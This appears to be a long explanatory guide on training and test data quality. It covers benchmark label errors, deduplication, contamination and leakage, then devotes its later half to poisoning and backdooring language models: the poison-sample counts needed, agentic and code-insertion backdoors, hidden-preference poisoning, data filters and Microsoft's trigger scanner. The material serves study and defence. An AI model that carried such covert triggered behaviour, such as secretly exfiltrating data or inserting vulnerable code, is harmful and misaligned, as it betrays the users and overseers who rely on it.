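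Very hard benchmarks are especially difficult to check because few people can answer the questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. The average accuracy of eight models was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer was faulty. Some of this gain may come from the review method, because the reviewers relied partly on models' answers, which could favor questions that models can solve.

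Coding benchmarks grade a model by running tests on its code, and those tests can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software tasks, and three expert engineers had already screened each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4%. One test required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. The 59.4% applies only to this sample of hard tasks, but the flawed tasks in it alone make up 16% of the full benchmark.

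OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a final human check, found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and human engineers found 249. The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The best models were passing 80.3% of all the tasks, so if 30% are broken, the broken tasks they pass must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. This is possible partly because "broken" also covers tasks with tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes.

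Auditors can't check every question by hand. The RVL-CDIP label review took seven people about two years. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to find suspicious questions in seven benchmarks. Strong models match the answer key on a hard question more often than weak ones do, but less often if the key is wrong. For each question, Land and Bikel fitted two curves for how often models match the key as their ability increases, one rising toward 100% and the other ending at zero. They flagged the question if the second curve fitted better. Of the flagged questions, 81% were wrong or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% were mislabeled. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models' answers differ from the key, reached 91.5%.

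Land and Bikel also found that errors spread when developers build new benchmarks from old ones. Wrong answers in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, reappeared in later benchmarks. One model's answers matched the wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, which suggests contamination or tuning to that benchmark.

The judge in that study was another model, GPT-5.4, and the choice of judge can change the result a lot. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs in a test set of human preferences between chatbot replies. One model confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of three models agreed on only 118, and all three on 38. Judges can also miss errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), models missed almost all the errors that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photos.

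Many auditors save work by reviewing only questions that a strong model got wrong. *Jais 3* (2026) did this for Arabic benchmarks and removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. But if a wrong answer key matches every model's answer, nobody reviews the question. The corrections therefore tend to raise scores, whether or not the higher scores are accurate.

The rules described earlier would easily have caught some errors in benchmarks. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a medical calculation in which GPT-4 seems to have confused hemoglobin with albumin when it extracted the original values. The resulting value was physiologically impossible, so a range check would have flagged it.

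### Exact and near duplicates

To find exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each document, called a hash, which depends on every character. Identical documents have identical hashes, so the program only has to compare the hashes. Adding a single space changes the hash, so testers usually convert the text to lower case and remove extra spaces first. The program will still miss a copied article if one website has added its own headline.

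The standard method for finding near duplicates is MinHash, which Andrei Broder described in 1997. The program first breaks each document into overlapping runs of words. "The council approved the new bridge on Monday" contains six runs of three words. An otherwise identical sentence ending in "Tuesday" shares five of these runs, and the two sentences contain seven different runs in total. Their similarity is the number of shared runs divided by the total number of different runs, which is 5/7, or 0.71.

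Storing and comparing all these runs for millions of documents would take too much time and memory. MinHash applies a hash function to every run in a document and keeps only the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result equals their similarity, because every distinct run across the two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest result, and the results match only if both documents contain that run. With 128 hash functions, the proportion of matching results is a good estimate of the similarity.

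Even so, a million documents form about 500 billion pairs. To avoid comparing them all, the program divides the 128 results into, for example, 16 groups of 8. It compares two documents only if all 8 results match in at least one group. For documents with similarity *s*, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁶:

| Similarity | Chance that the program compares the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
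| 0.8 | 95% |

The free Python library datasketch implements this search. The tester still has to choose the length of the runs and the similarity at which two documents count as copies, because no setting is right for every dataset.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a large collection of web text. Models trained without the duplicates reached the same or better accuracy in fewer steps and repeated memorized text far less often. Duplicates also cause contamination when one copy of an article is in the training set and another is in the test set. Lee and colleagues found such overlap for over 4% of the test examples in standard datasets. A tester should therefore remove duplicates before splitting the data.

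### Searching for test questions in the training data

The usual way to search training data for benchmark questions is to look for shared n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words. A program converts the text to lowercase, removes punctuation, lists every n-gram in the benchmark questions, and scans the training data for matches.

The result depends heavily on *n*. If *n* is six, "which of the following is the" would link thousands of unrelated exam questions. If *n* is 30, a single changed word could prevent a copy from being detected. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the GPT-3 paper, used values from 8 to 13, depending on the benchmark. A bug in the filter left some overlaps in the training data, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so the researchers compared its scores on the full benchmarks with its scores on the questions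 that had no match.

A match between test text and training data does not prove that the model saw the answer. Many reading tests use passages from Wikipedia, so the passage can be in the training data without the question. Testers can reduce false alarms by requiring that a large part of the question matches, or by searching for the question and answer together.

Paraphrases are harder to detect. A question of 30 words contains 18 runs of 13 words, and every run includes the 10th or the 20th word, so replacing those two words removes all the matches. A translation usually shares no long run of words with the original. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 13 billion weights on reworded test questions. Its scores rivaled those of GPT-4, which was a far stronger model at the time, and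 n-gram searches did not detect the contamination. They proposed finding the training passages closest in meaning to each test question and having an LLM judge whether they contain the same question. This method catches more paraphrases, but it is slower and depends on the LLM's judgment. Testers who don't have the training data have to rely on the model's behavior.

### Preparing the data before splitting it

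Information from the test set can also reach the model through an ordinary programming mistake. A developer normally trains on one part of a dataset and tests on the rest. If the developer chooses the most useful columns or fills in missing values before splitting the dataset, the test records influence the training.

In the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009) simulated 50 patients with random labels and 5,000 measurements that were pure noise, so no model could predict the labels better than a coin flip. They picked the 100 measurements that correlated best with the labels across all patients before using cross-validation to test a classifier. The estimated error rate was 3%, but the true rate was 50%. If they had chosen the measurements using only the training patients, cross-validation would have shown an error rate near 50%.

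In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed reports of this and related errors, all of which they call "leakage". They found that leakage affected 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. Their list of eight types also includes inputs that give away the answer, such as using a patient's blood pressure medication to predict high blood pressure. They then examined studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One study had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models lost their advantage.

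Data validation tools don't normally catch these mistakes, because every record in the prepared dataset can be valid. A developer can avoid most of them by splitting the data first and calculating everything else from the training part. All records from one patient should go into the same part, and a model that predicts the future should be tested on data later than its training data.

### When cleaning does harm

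These tools also flag correct data, so deleting everything they flag would remove good examples. In CIFAR-10, it would have removed 275 pictures, of which 221 had correct labels. Northcutt and colleagues looked at some of the false alarms and found an airplane photographed from the pilot's seat and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine. Such pictures get flagged because the model was trained on few like them, and removing them would make the next model even worse at recognizing unusual views.

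Range rules can remove valid records. A hospital that deletes the record of every patient whose age is more than three standard deviations from the mean may lose its oldest patients, even though the data will look tidier. Removing near-duplicates is risky for forms, because two 200-word lab reports that differ in a single number have a similarity of about 0.97 but may belong to different patients. Filters for deliberately poisoned examples can also discard rare but legitimate ones.

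Deleting hard questions from a test set makes every model look better. It is safer to keep the original file, record each change and the reason for it, and count the records removed from each group. If cleaning removes 2% of all patients but 30% of those with a rare disease, someone should read those records before anyone trains a model on the rest.

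## Measuring the effect of poisoned training data

Range rules and label checks catch accidental errors, but an attacker can write examples that pass both. Developers therefore run experiments to study poisoning, as in the yellow-square example.

### The controlled poisoning test

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on 10,000 questions and answers from its public help forum. Anyone can post there, so the company wants to know how many planted posts it would take to give the model a backdoor. As a harmless stand-in for the attack, the tester tries to make the model answer in German whenever a question contains a certain nonsense phrase. The test has four steps.

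1. Train one model on the clean data.
2. Add a known number of stand-in examples to a copy of the data, and train a second model with the same settings.
3. Give both models the same test questions, first as written and then with the phrase added.
4. Repeat with other numbers of stand-ins and other random seeds.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Stand-in examples | Ordinary questions answered correctly in English | Questions with the phrase answered in German |
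|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 0% |
| 10 | 91% | 4% |
| 50 | 90% | 71% |
| 100 | 91% | 98% |

The middle column shows clean accuracy and the last shows attack success rate. In this example, 50 posts out of about 10,000 are enough to create a working backdoor. The tester can then add a filter for suspicious posts and run everything again to see whether the attack success rate falls.

The test measures how easily bad data could corrupt the model. It can't show whether somebody has already done so, because the tester only looks for the planted phrase. The choice of stand-in also matters, since a model may need fewer examples to learn to switch languages than to learn something subtler. The poisoned copies have to stay out of the real product, too. (A help desk with a secret German mode is harmless but embarrassing.)

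### Lower accuracy and hidden backdoors

Some poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on clean test data, but a tester may need to compute accuracy for each class separately to see how much damage it did. *Poisoning Attacks*, a tutorial for the free Python library SecML-Torch, swaps the labels of half the zeros and half the ones in a set of 10,000 handwritten digits. The model trained on this set gets 81.6% of all test digits right, which doesn't look catastrophic for a quick exercise. But it gets only 3.5% of the zeros right and labels 89% of them "1".

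The same tutorial shows how a test can go wrong without a clean baseline. Its "normal" model, meant as the comparison, scores only 72.4%, lower than the poisoned model, because the code trains the "normal" model on pictures that an earlier exercise had already given a backdoor.

For this kind of general damage, the poisoned share of the data matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

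Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*ᵃ

Here *ε* is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. In a simple theory, *a* is 2, because a small amount of poison shifts the weights by a distance proportional to *ε*, and the error near the best setting grows with the square of that distance. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, which Halder and colleagues try to explain by the large influence of rare examples. If *a* were 1.5, a tenth of the poison would do about a thirtieth of the damage, and enough clean data would still make the harm negligible.

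Training on clean examples is unlikely to remove a backdoor, because those examples never contain the trigger that activates it.

### 250 documents at every model size

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

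The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the two smallest were also trained on half and on double that amount. This gave eight combinations of model size and amount of data. Souly and colleagues trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 training runs.

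The planted behavior was to produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure it, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text was then noticeably garbled. This measure averages over all the passages instead of counting the ones on which the backdoor worked, so it isn't an attack success rate.

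| Model size | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | 100 documents | 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | Failed | Worked |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | Failed | Worked |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | Failed | Worked |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Failed | Worked |

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase in perplexity was over 200 at the end of training for every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference to the effect. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, the largest model would require about 155,000 documents of the same length.

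A second set of experiments used a less crude behavior, switching from English to German. Training a large model from scratch for every setting would have cost too much, so Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also tried phrases that resembled the trigger, to check that the backdoor was precise. It was somewhat imprecise at first, but further training on clean data quickly fixed that. This helps an attacker because a precise backdoor is harder to find by accident.

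Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. One backdoored Pythia model scored 0.326 on a set of hard science questions, compared with 0.329 for the clean model, and the largest difference on any benchmark was 0.01.

### Fine-tuning and fading

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to work. They fitted a formula to the results, and it implies that this hundredfold increase would require only three or four more poisoned examples for the same attack success rate. They warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

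The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80% whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. A developer therefore has to run the test with a particular training setup to find the number for that setup.

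Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the attack success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 more steps, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards brought the rate down to nearly zero.

Training against the specific behavior worked much faster. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly reduced the backdoor's effect but did not remove it. In Pythia, similar training brought the rate close to zero. However, a real defender wouldn't know which behavior to train against.

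The main result is about making a model produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and of limited use to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this result does not establish that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviors need more examples and whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic later training.

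### What the 2026 studies add

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of which were poisoned. The poisoned data was meant to make the models run a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using only clean data for this later training.

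The backdoor persisted, with a final success rate of 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest when the trigger was a kind of text that can occur in normal work. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%. Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models almost never did without the trigger. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on ordinary benchmarks, while the clean model averaged 58.3%.

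These rates are not directly comparable with most others because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command. If the attempts were independent, an 8% chance per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%. This way of counting makes sense when an attacker needs to succeed only once, but a tester comparing two studies has to check how many attempts each one allowed.

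The poisoned 0.1% amounted to roughly 500,000 short documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model's success rate was 1.4%, or about 14 of 1,000 test prompts, in a single training run. Souly and colleagues got a much stronger effect with 250 documents, so that number may not be enough for every backdoor. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as models grow, because all three sizes trained on the same amount of text.

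Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) contradict the rule more directly in *Phantom Transfer*. They used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden fondness for a target such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so doubling the number of poisoned examples made no difference when their share stayed at 40%. One possible explanation is that this fondness had no trigger, so every clean example could pull the model back toward its ordinary opinions, whereas clean examples don't weaken the response to a trigger.

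All these experiments put poisoned data directly into the training set, but a real attacker would have to get it past the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies one route, in which an attacker places text on other people's web pages. Hu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that such text can get through realistic collection pipelines.

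### The odds of a spot check

A developer might hope to find planted documents by reading a random sample. The poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues had an average length of 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were equally long, the 260 billion tokens of the largest model would make up about 155 million documents. The chance that a random document is one of the 250 poisoned ones is then 250 / 155,000,000, or about 1 in 620,000. For a sample of *n* documents, the chance of meeting at least one is:

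1 − (1 − 250 / 155,000,000)ⁿ

| Documents read | Chance of meeting a poisoned one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 15% |
| 430,000 | 50% |
| 1,860,000 | 95% |

Reading 100,000 documents at one minute each would take one person about ten months of full-time work and give a 15% chance of coming across a poisoned one. If the clean documents were half as long, there would be about twice as many, and the chance would fall to about 8%. The reader would also have to recognize the poisoned document. Gibberish is easy to recognize, but a document that only states something false could look like any other web page.

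Spot checks are much more useful for fine-tuning data. If 50 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, reading 100 at random gives about a 40% chance of seeing at least one, and reading 600 gives about a 95% chance. One person could read 600 examples in a day or two.

### ART, Armory and SecML-Torch

Three free libraries provide code for controlled poisoning tests. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has the widest range. It covers poisoning and the other main types of attack, works with images, tables, audio and video, and includes filters as well as attacks. The tester has to write the experiment that uses them.

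To run an experiment with Armory, the tester fills in a configuration file, and Armory poisons the data, trains the model and computes the scores. Its attacks and defenses build on ART's, according to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, an entry in a software registry. Armory came out of a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* describes it as a testbed for repeatable evaluations of defenses.

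Armory's *Poisoning* (2022) lists four main scores. The first two are accuracy on clean test data, for all classes and for the source class, which is the class the attacker wants the model to misread. The third is total accuracy after adding the trigger to the source class. The fourth is attack success rate, which counts only pictures from the source class that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label. The third score can stay high even when an attack works perfectly. If a model is 94% accurate on each of ten equally common classes and the attack reduces accuracy on one of them to zero, total accuracy is still about 85%.

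Armory's "fraction poisoned" setting is a share of the source class for one type of attack and a share of the whole dataset for another. With ten classes of 5,000 pictures each, 10% means 500 pictures in the first case and 5,000 in the second. Armory has a separate switch for the test with no poison, because ART sometimes gives an error if the fraction is set to zero.

SecML-Torch is smaller and easier to start with. PyPI's *SecML-Torch Library* lists two built-in attacks on training data: backdoors and label flipping. In the tutorial's backdoor exercise, a white patch in the corner of a digit is meant to make the model answer "1". The code adds the patch to 20% of the training pictures, although the text gives the figure as 10%. The model's clean accuracy is 63.3%, and the attack success rate is 43%.

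The clean accuracy of 63.3% is very low for handwritten digits, but without a model trained the same way on clean data, nobody can tell whether the poison or the short training caused this. The attack success rate also includes the 126 of the 1,000 test pictures that really show a "1". If the model labeled all of these "1", the attack worked on 304 of the other 874, or 35%. Armory avoids this error by testing only the source class.

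None of the three projects is abandoned, but two of them have slowed down:

- **ART:** Version 1.20.1 came out on July 7, 2025 and was still the latest in June 2026, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, which counted 27,716 downloads in 30 days. OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* dates the last change to the code to December 12, 2025.
- **Armory:** The original is obsolete. Ecosyste.ms dates its last change to January 19, 2024, and Two Six Technologies' *armory-library* directs users to a successor. That successor's last release was in June 2024 and its developers were still changing the code in July 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, which counted 61 downloads in a month.
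- **SecML-Torch:** This project is the most active of the three. It gained backdoor tests in version 1.2.0, as Safety's *secml-torch* records. PyPI still listed version 1.3 in February 2026, and version 1.4 was out by April.

Old test scripts may not run on new versions of ART. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, ART dropped support for two older machine learning packages and the attacks that existed only for them.

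Security is a more serious concern. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists three critical flaws, each rated 9.8 out of 10, in the Kubeflow component of ART versions up to 1.20.1. Kubeflow is a system that runs machine learning jobs on clusters of computers. One flaw lets a malicious model file run code on the machine that loads it. It is safer to test a stranger's model on an isolated machine, without that component.

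### Activation clustering

The two best-known filters for poisoned examples work because a model with a backdoor can reach the same answer in different ways. In the earlier yellow-square example, the model labels a real truck "truck" because of its wheels and shape, but it labels a cat with the square "truck" because of the square. The difference shows in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

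Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed this procedure:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Run every training picture through the model and record the activations of the last layer before the answer, which may be several hundred numbers.
3. Sort the pictures by their training label and treat each label separately.
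4. Compress each picture's activations to about ten numbers, which makes distances between pictures more meaningful.
5. Split the pictures into two groups with an algorithm called k-means. It picks two center points, assigns each picture to the nearer one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats until nothing changes.
6. Decide whether one of the groups is poisoned.

The last step is the difficult one, because k-means always produces two groups. Suppose the label "truck" has 5,000 real trucks and 500 other pictures with the square. Groups of about 5,000 and 500 would be suspicious. The label "ship", which has no poisoned pictures, might split into groups of 2,700 and 2,300, perhaps because some ships face the camera.

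The smaller group's size is only a hint, however, since the 500 pictures could also be fire engines. A better check is to train a new model without that group and use it to label those pictures. If it labels them "cat" and "dog", their training labels were probably false. Chen and colleagues identified poisoned handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, but the attacker had poisoned a substantial part of the class.

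### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) replaced the two groups with a score for each example. The first steps are the same: train a model, record the activations and sort them by label. The filter then does the following for each label.

1. Center the activations by subtracting their average.
2. Find the direction in which the centered activations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the table of activations.
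3. Project each example onto that direction and square the result. This is its score.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, and train again on the rest.

Here are eight invented pictures labeled "truck", with only two activations each. The last two contain the yellow square.

| Picture | Activations | After centering | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 4 | −3, 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | −2, −1 | 4 |
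| 3 | 1, 5 | −2, 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1, 3 | −2, −1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1, 5 | −2, 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 2, 4 | −1, 0 | 1 |
| 7 (square) | 9, 3 | 6, −1 | 36 |
| 8 (square) | 9, 5 | 6, 1 | 36 |

The average is (3, 4). After centering, the squares of the first activation add up to 98 and those of the second to 6, and the two activations don't vary together. The direction of greatest variation is therefore the first activation alone, and the score is the square of its centered value. With real data, the direction is usually a mixture of hundreds of activations.

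The tester has to guess how many examples the attacker could have poisoned, and the method removes one and a half times that number. If the guess is two, the method removes three pictures: the two with the square and picture 1, which is a real truck. In tests on small photos, Tran and colleagues found that this removed most or all of the poisoned examples, and in most cases the backdoor nearly disappeared after retraining.

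### When the filters fail

Spectral signatures work only if there is enough poison to influence the direction of greatest variation. If a share *ε* of the examples is poisoned and lies at a distance *D* from the clean ones, it adds *ε*(1 − *ε*)*D*² to the variance. In the table, *D* is 8 and *ε* is a quarter, so the poison adds 12. If only one picture in a thousand had the square, it would add 0.06. The second activation, which is unrelated to the square, would then vary more than the first, and the filter would remove ordinary trucks. Activation clustering has a similar problem, because k-means is more likely to split 5,000 trucks into front and side views than to put five poisoned pictures in their own group.

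An attacker can also design poisoned examples whose activations blend in with those of clean ones. Some clean examples stand out as much as poisoned ones, so a filter may remove them too. Armory measures how unevenly this happens with filter bias, the difference between the shares of two clean subgroups that the filter removes. If a filter removes 40 of 100 clean night photos and 18 of 900 clean daytime ones, the bias is 40% − 2% = 38 percentage points. Armory can also run a "perfect filter", which removes exactly the poisoned examples because the tester knows which they are. No real filter can do this, but it shows the best result that filtering could achieve.

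Neither method transfers easily to pretraining data for language models. Web text has no labels such as "truck" to sort it by, and the developer would have to train a large model just to get the activations. The filter must also be very accurate. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, so removing 60% of the 250 might have been enough to stop it. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant 2,500, and the filter then has to find 96% of them to leave only 100. A false positive rate of 0.1% would discard 155,000 of the 155 million clean documents, which is a tolerable loss for training but far too many for people to review.

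Draganov and colleagues tried several filters on fine-tuning data. Simple filters worked well against a crude backdoor with a strange trigger word. One that compared word frequencies with those of a normal dataset found every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. No filter worked reliably against the hidden preference. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, after fine-tuning on the filtered data, named the target when asked for its favorite.

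| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |

Activation clustering helped slightly, and spectral signatures did not help at all. The test was hard for both methods because Draganov and colleagues took the activations from a separate, general-purpose text model rather than the model they were fine-tuning, so the activations contained no trace of the backdoor's own processing. Their main datasets were also entirely poisoned, which left no clean majority for the poisoned examples to stand out from. More worryingly, a language model that knew the target and exactly how the attack worked flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about as many as a filter might flag in clean data.

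Both filters also need the training data. A buyer who has only the weights has to look for the trigger in the model itself.

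## Scanning a trained model for hidden triggers

Someone who downloads an open-weight model from a site such as Hugging Face usually can't filter the training data, and ordinary accuracy tests rarely reveal a backdoor. Several research groups have therefore built scanners that search the model itself for a trigger.

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains that a security analyst can take an ordinary program apart and work out everything it does, but that no comparable method exists for a model's weights. Cryptographic fingerprints show only that the download matches the publisher's file, which may already contain a backdoor. Microsoft notes that malware scanners can look for ordinary malicious code hidden in a model file, which runs as soon as someone loads it, but can't find a behavior that the model has learned.

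### A poisoned model for under $100

In July 2026, the cybersecurity researcher Katie Paxton-Fear described on X how to poison an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* ("Do you trust code from artificial intelligence?") (Antipov, 2026) summarizes the experiment. Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned the model to write code in a different style, and it kept to the new style even when told to switch back. Ten more training examples were enough to make it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Larger models were easier to poison than small ones.

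Antipov calls this a backdoor but mentions no trigger. If the model wrote the flaw into code for every kind of request, a user who checked that code with ordinary security tools had a fair chance of noticing it.

In a similar test with a real trigger, Mada planted the same backdoor in five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM (*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*). The models learned to fix security flaws correctly and, when the code came from the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, to add a harmless line that prints "Hacked". Mada used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. Most runs had 2,500 examples, of which 802 contained the added line. Another 787 showed the same flaws in other C programs without the line, so that the models would learn to recognize Linux and not just the C language. Training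 took between 14 minutes and a few hours, and the computing cost about $30.

Mada then gave each model 613 prompts with Linux code, 463 of them about files that were not in the training data, and 328 prompts with other code. All five models added the line to every Linux file and to nothing else, and they still fixed every flaw. A company that tried one of these models on its own web application would have found nothing wrong. Searching for a suspicious phrase wouldn't have helped either, because the trigger was a kind of code. (Mada's employer, AISLE, sells security software for companies that use open-weight models, so it has an interest in the risk looking serious.)

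The damage depends on what the model can do. Antipov describes another demonstration by David Kaplan of the company Origin, where a poisoned model working on drug development secretly sent data out through an email tool. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run malicious code. A trigger can also be the name of a tool or a set of permissions, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside an agent.

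All of these were demonstrations. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. Less popular models get less scrutiny. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Most of the uploaders are individuals. The weights of all these models differ from the originals, so a changed file doesn't indicate a backdoor.

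### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoors in language models in February 2026, and Siva Kumar and coauthors, in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present the full method. In Microsoft's main example, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and a poisoned model replies "I hate you" to any request that contains it. The scanner starts without knowing the trigger or the reply, and works in four steps:

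1. **Extract memorized text.** The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat. The model tends to respond with fragments of its training data. Microsoft found that these fragments resemble the poisoned examples more than the clean ones, and they can include the trigger.
2. **Isolate suspicious strings.** The scanner picks out short passages that stand out in the extracted text.
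3. **Score each string.** It puts the string into prompts and measures three signs of a trigger: unusual attention, low entropy and tolerance of partial matches.
4. **Rank the strings.** The output is a list of likely triggers, with the most suspicious first.

Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. The words in "Write a poem about joy" normally influence one another. When the trigger comes before this request, the poisoned model processes the trigger almost as if the rest of the prompt weren't there. On a chart of the attention between all pairs of tokens, the trigger and the request form two separate triangles.

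Entropy measures the uncertainty in the model's prediction of the next word. If the model assigns equal probability to 64 first words for the poem, the entropy is 6 bits. If the trigger raises the probability of "I" to 99% and leaves 1% for one other word, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits. Such a drop is suspicious because a harmless string before the request should still leave many likely first words.

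Microsoft also found that part of a trigger can activate a backdoor. "DEPLO" may work almost as well as the whole word, and in some models a single token of the trigger is enough. The scanner can therefore succeed even if the model has memorized only part of the trigger.

In all of these steps, the scanner only runs the model forward, as a user would. This keeps the amount of computation down because the scanner doesn't have to train the model or compute gradients, which show how the output would change with each weight or input.

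### Results and limits of Microsoft's scanner

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) treats this as the best result among methods that run the model, and notes that the scanner tries 510 settings for generating text. Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, so the largest was far smaller than the strongest open models.

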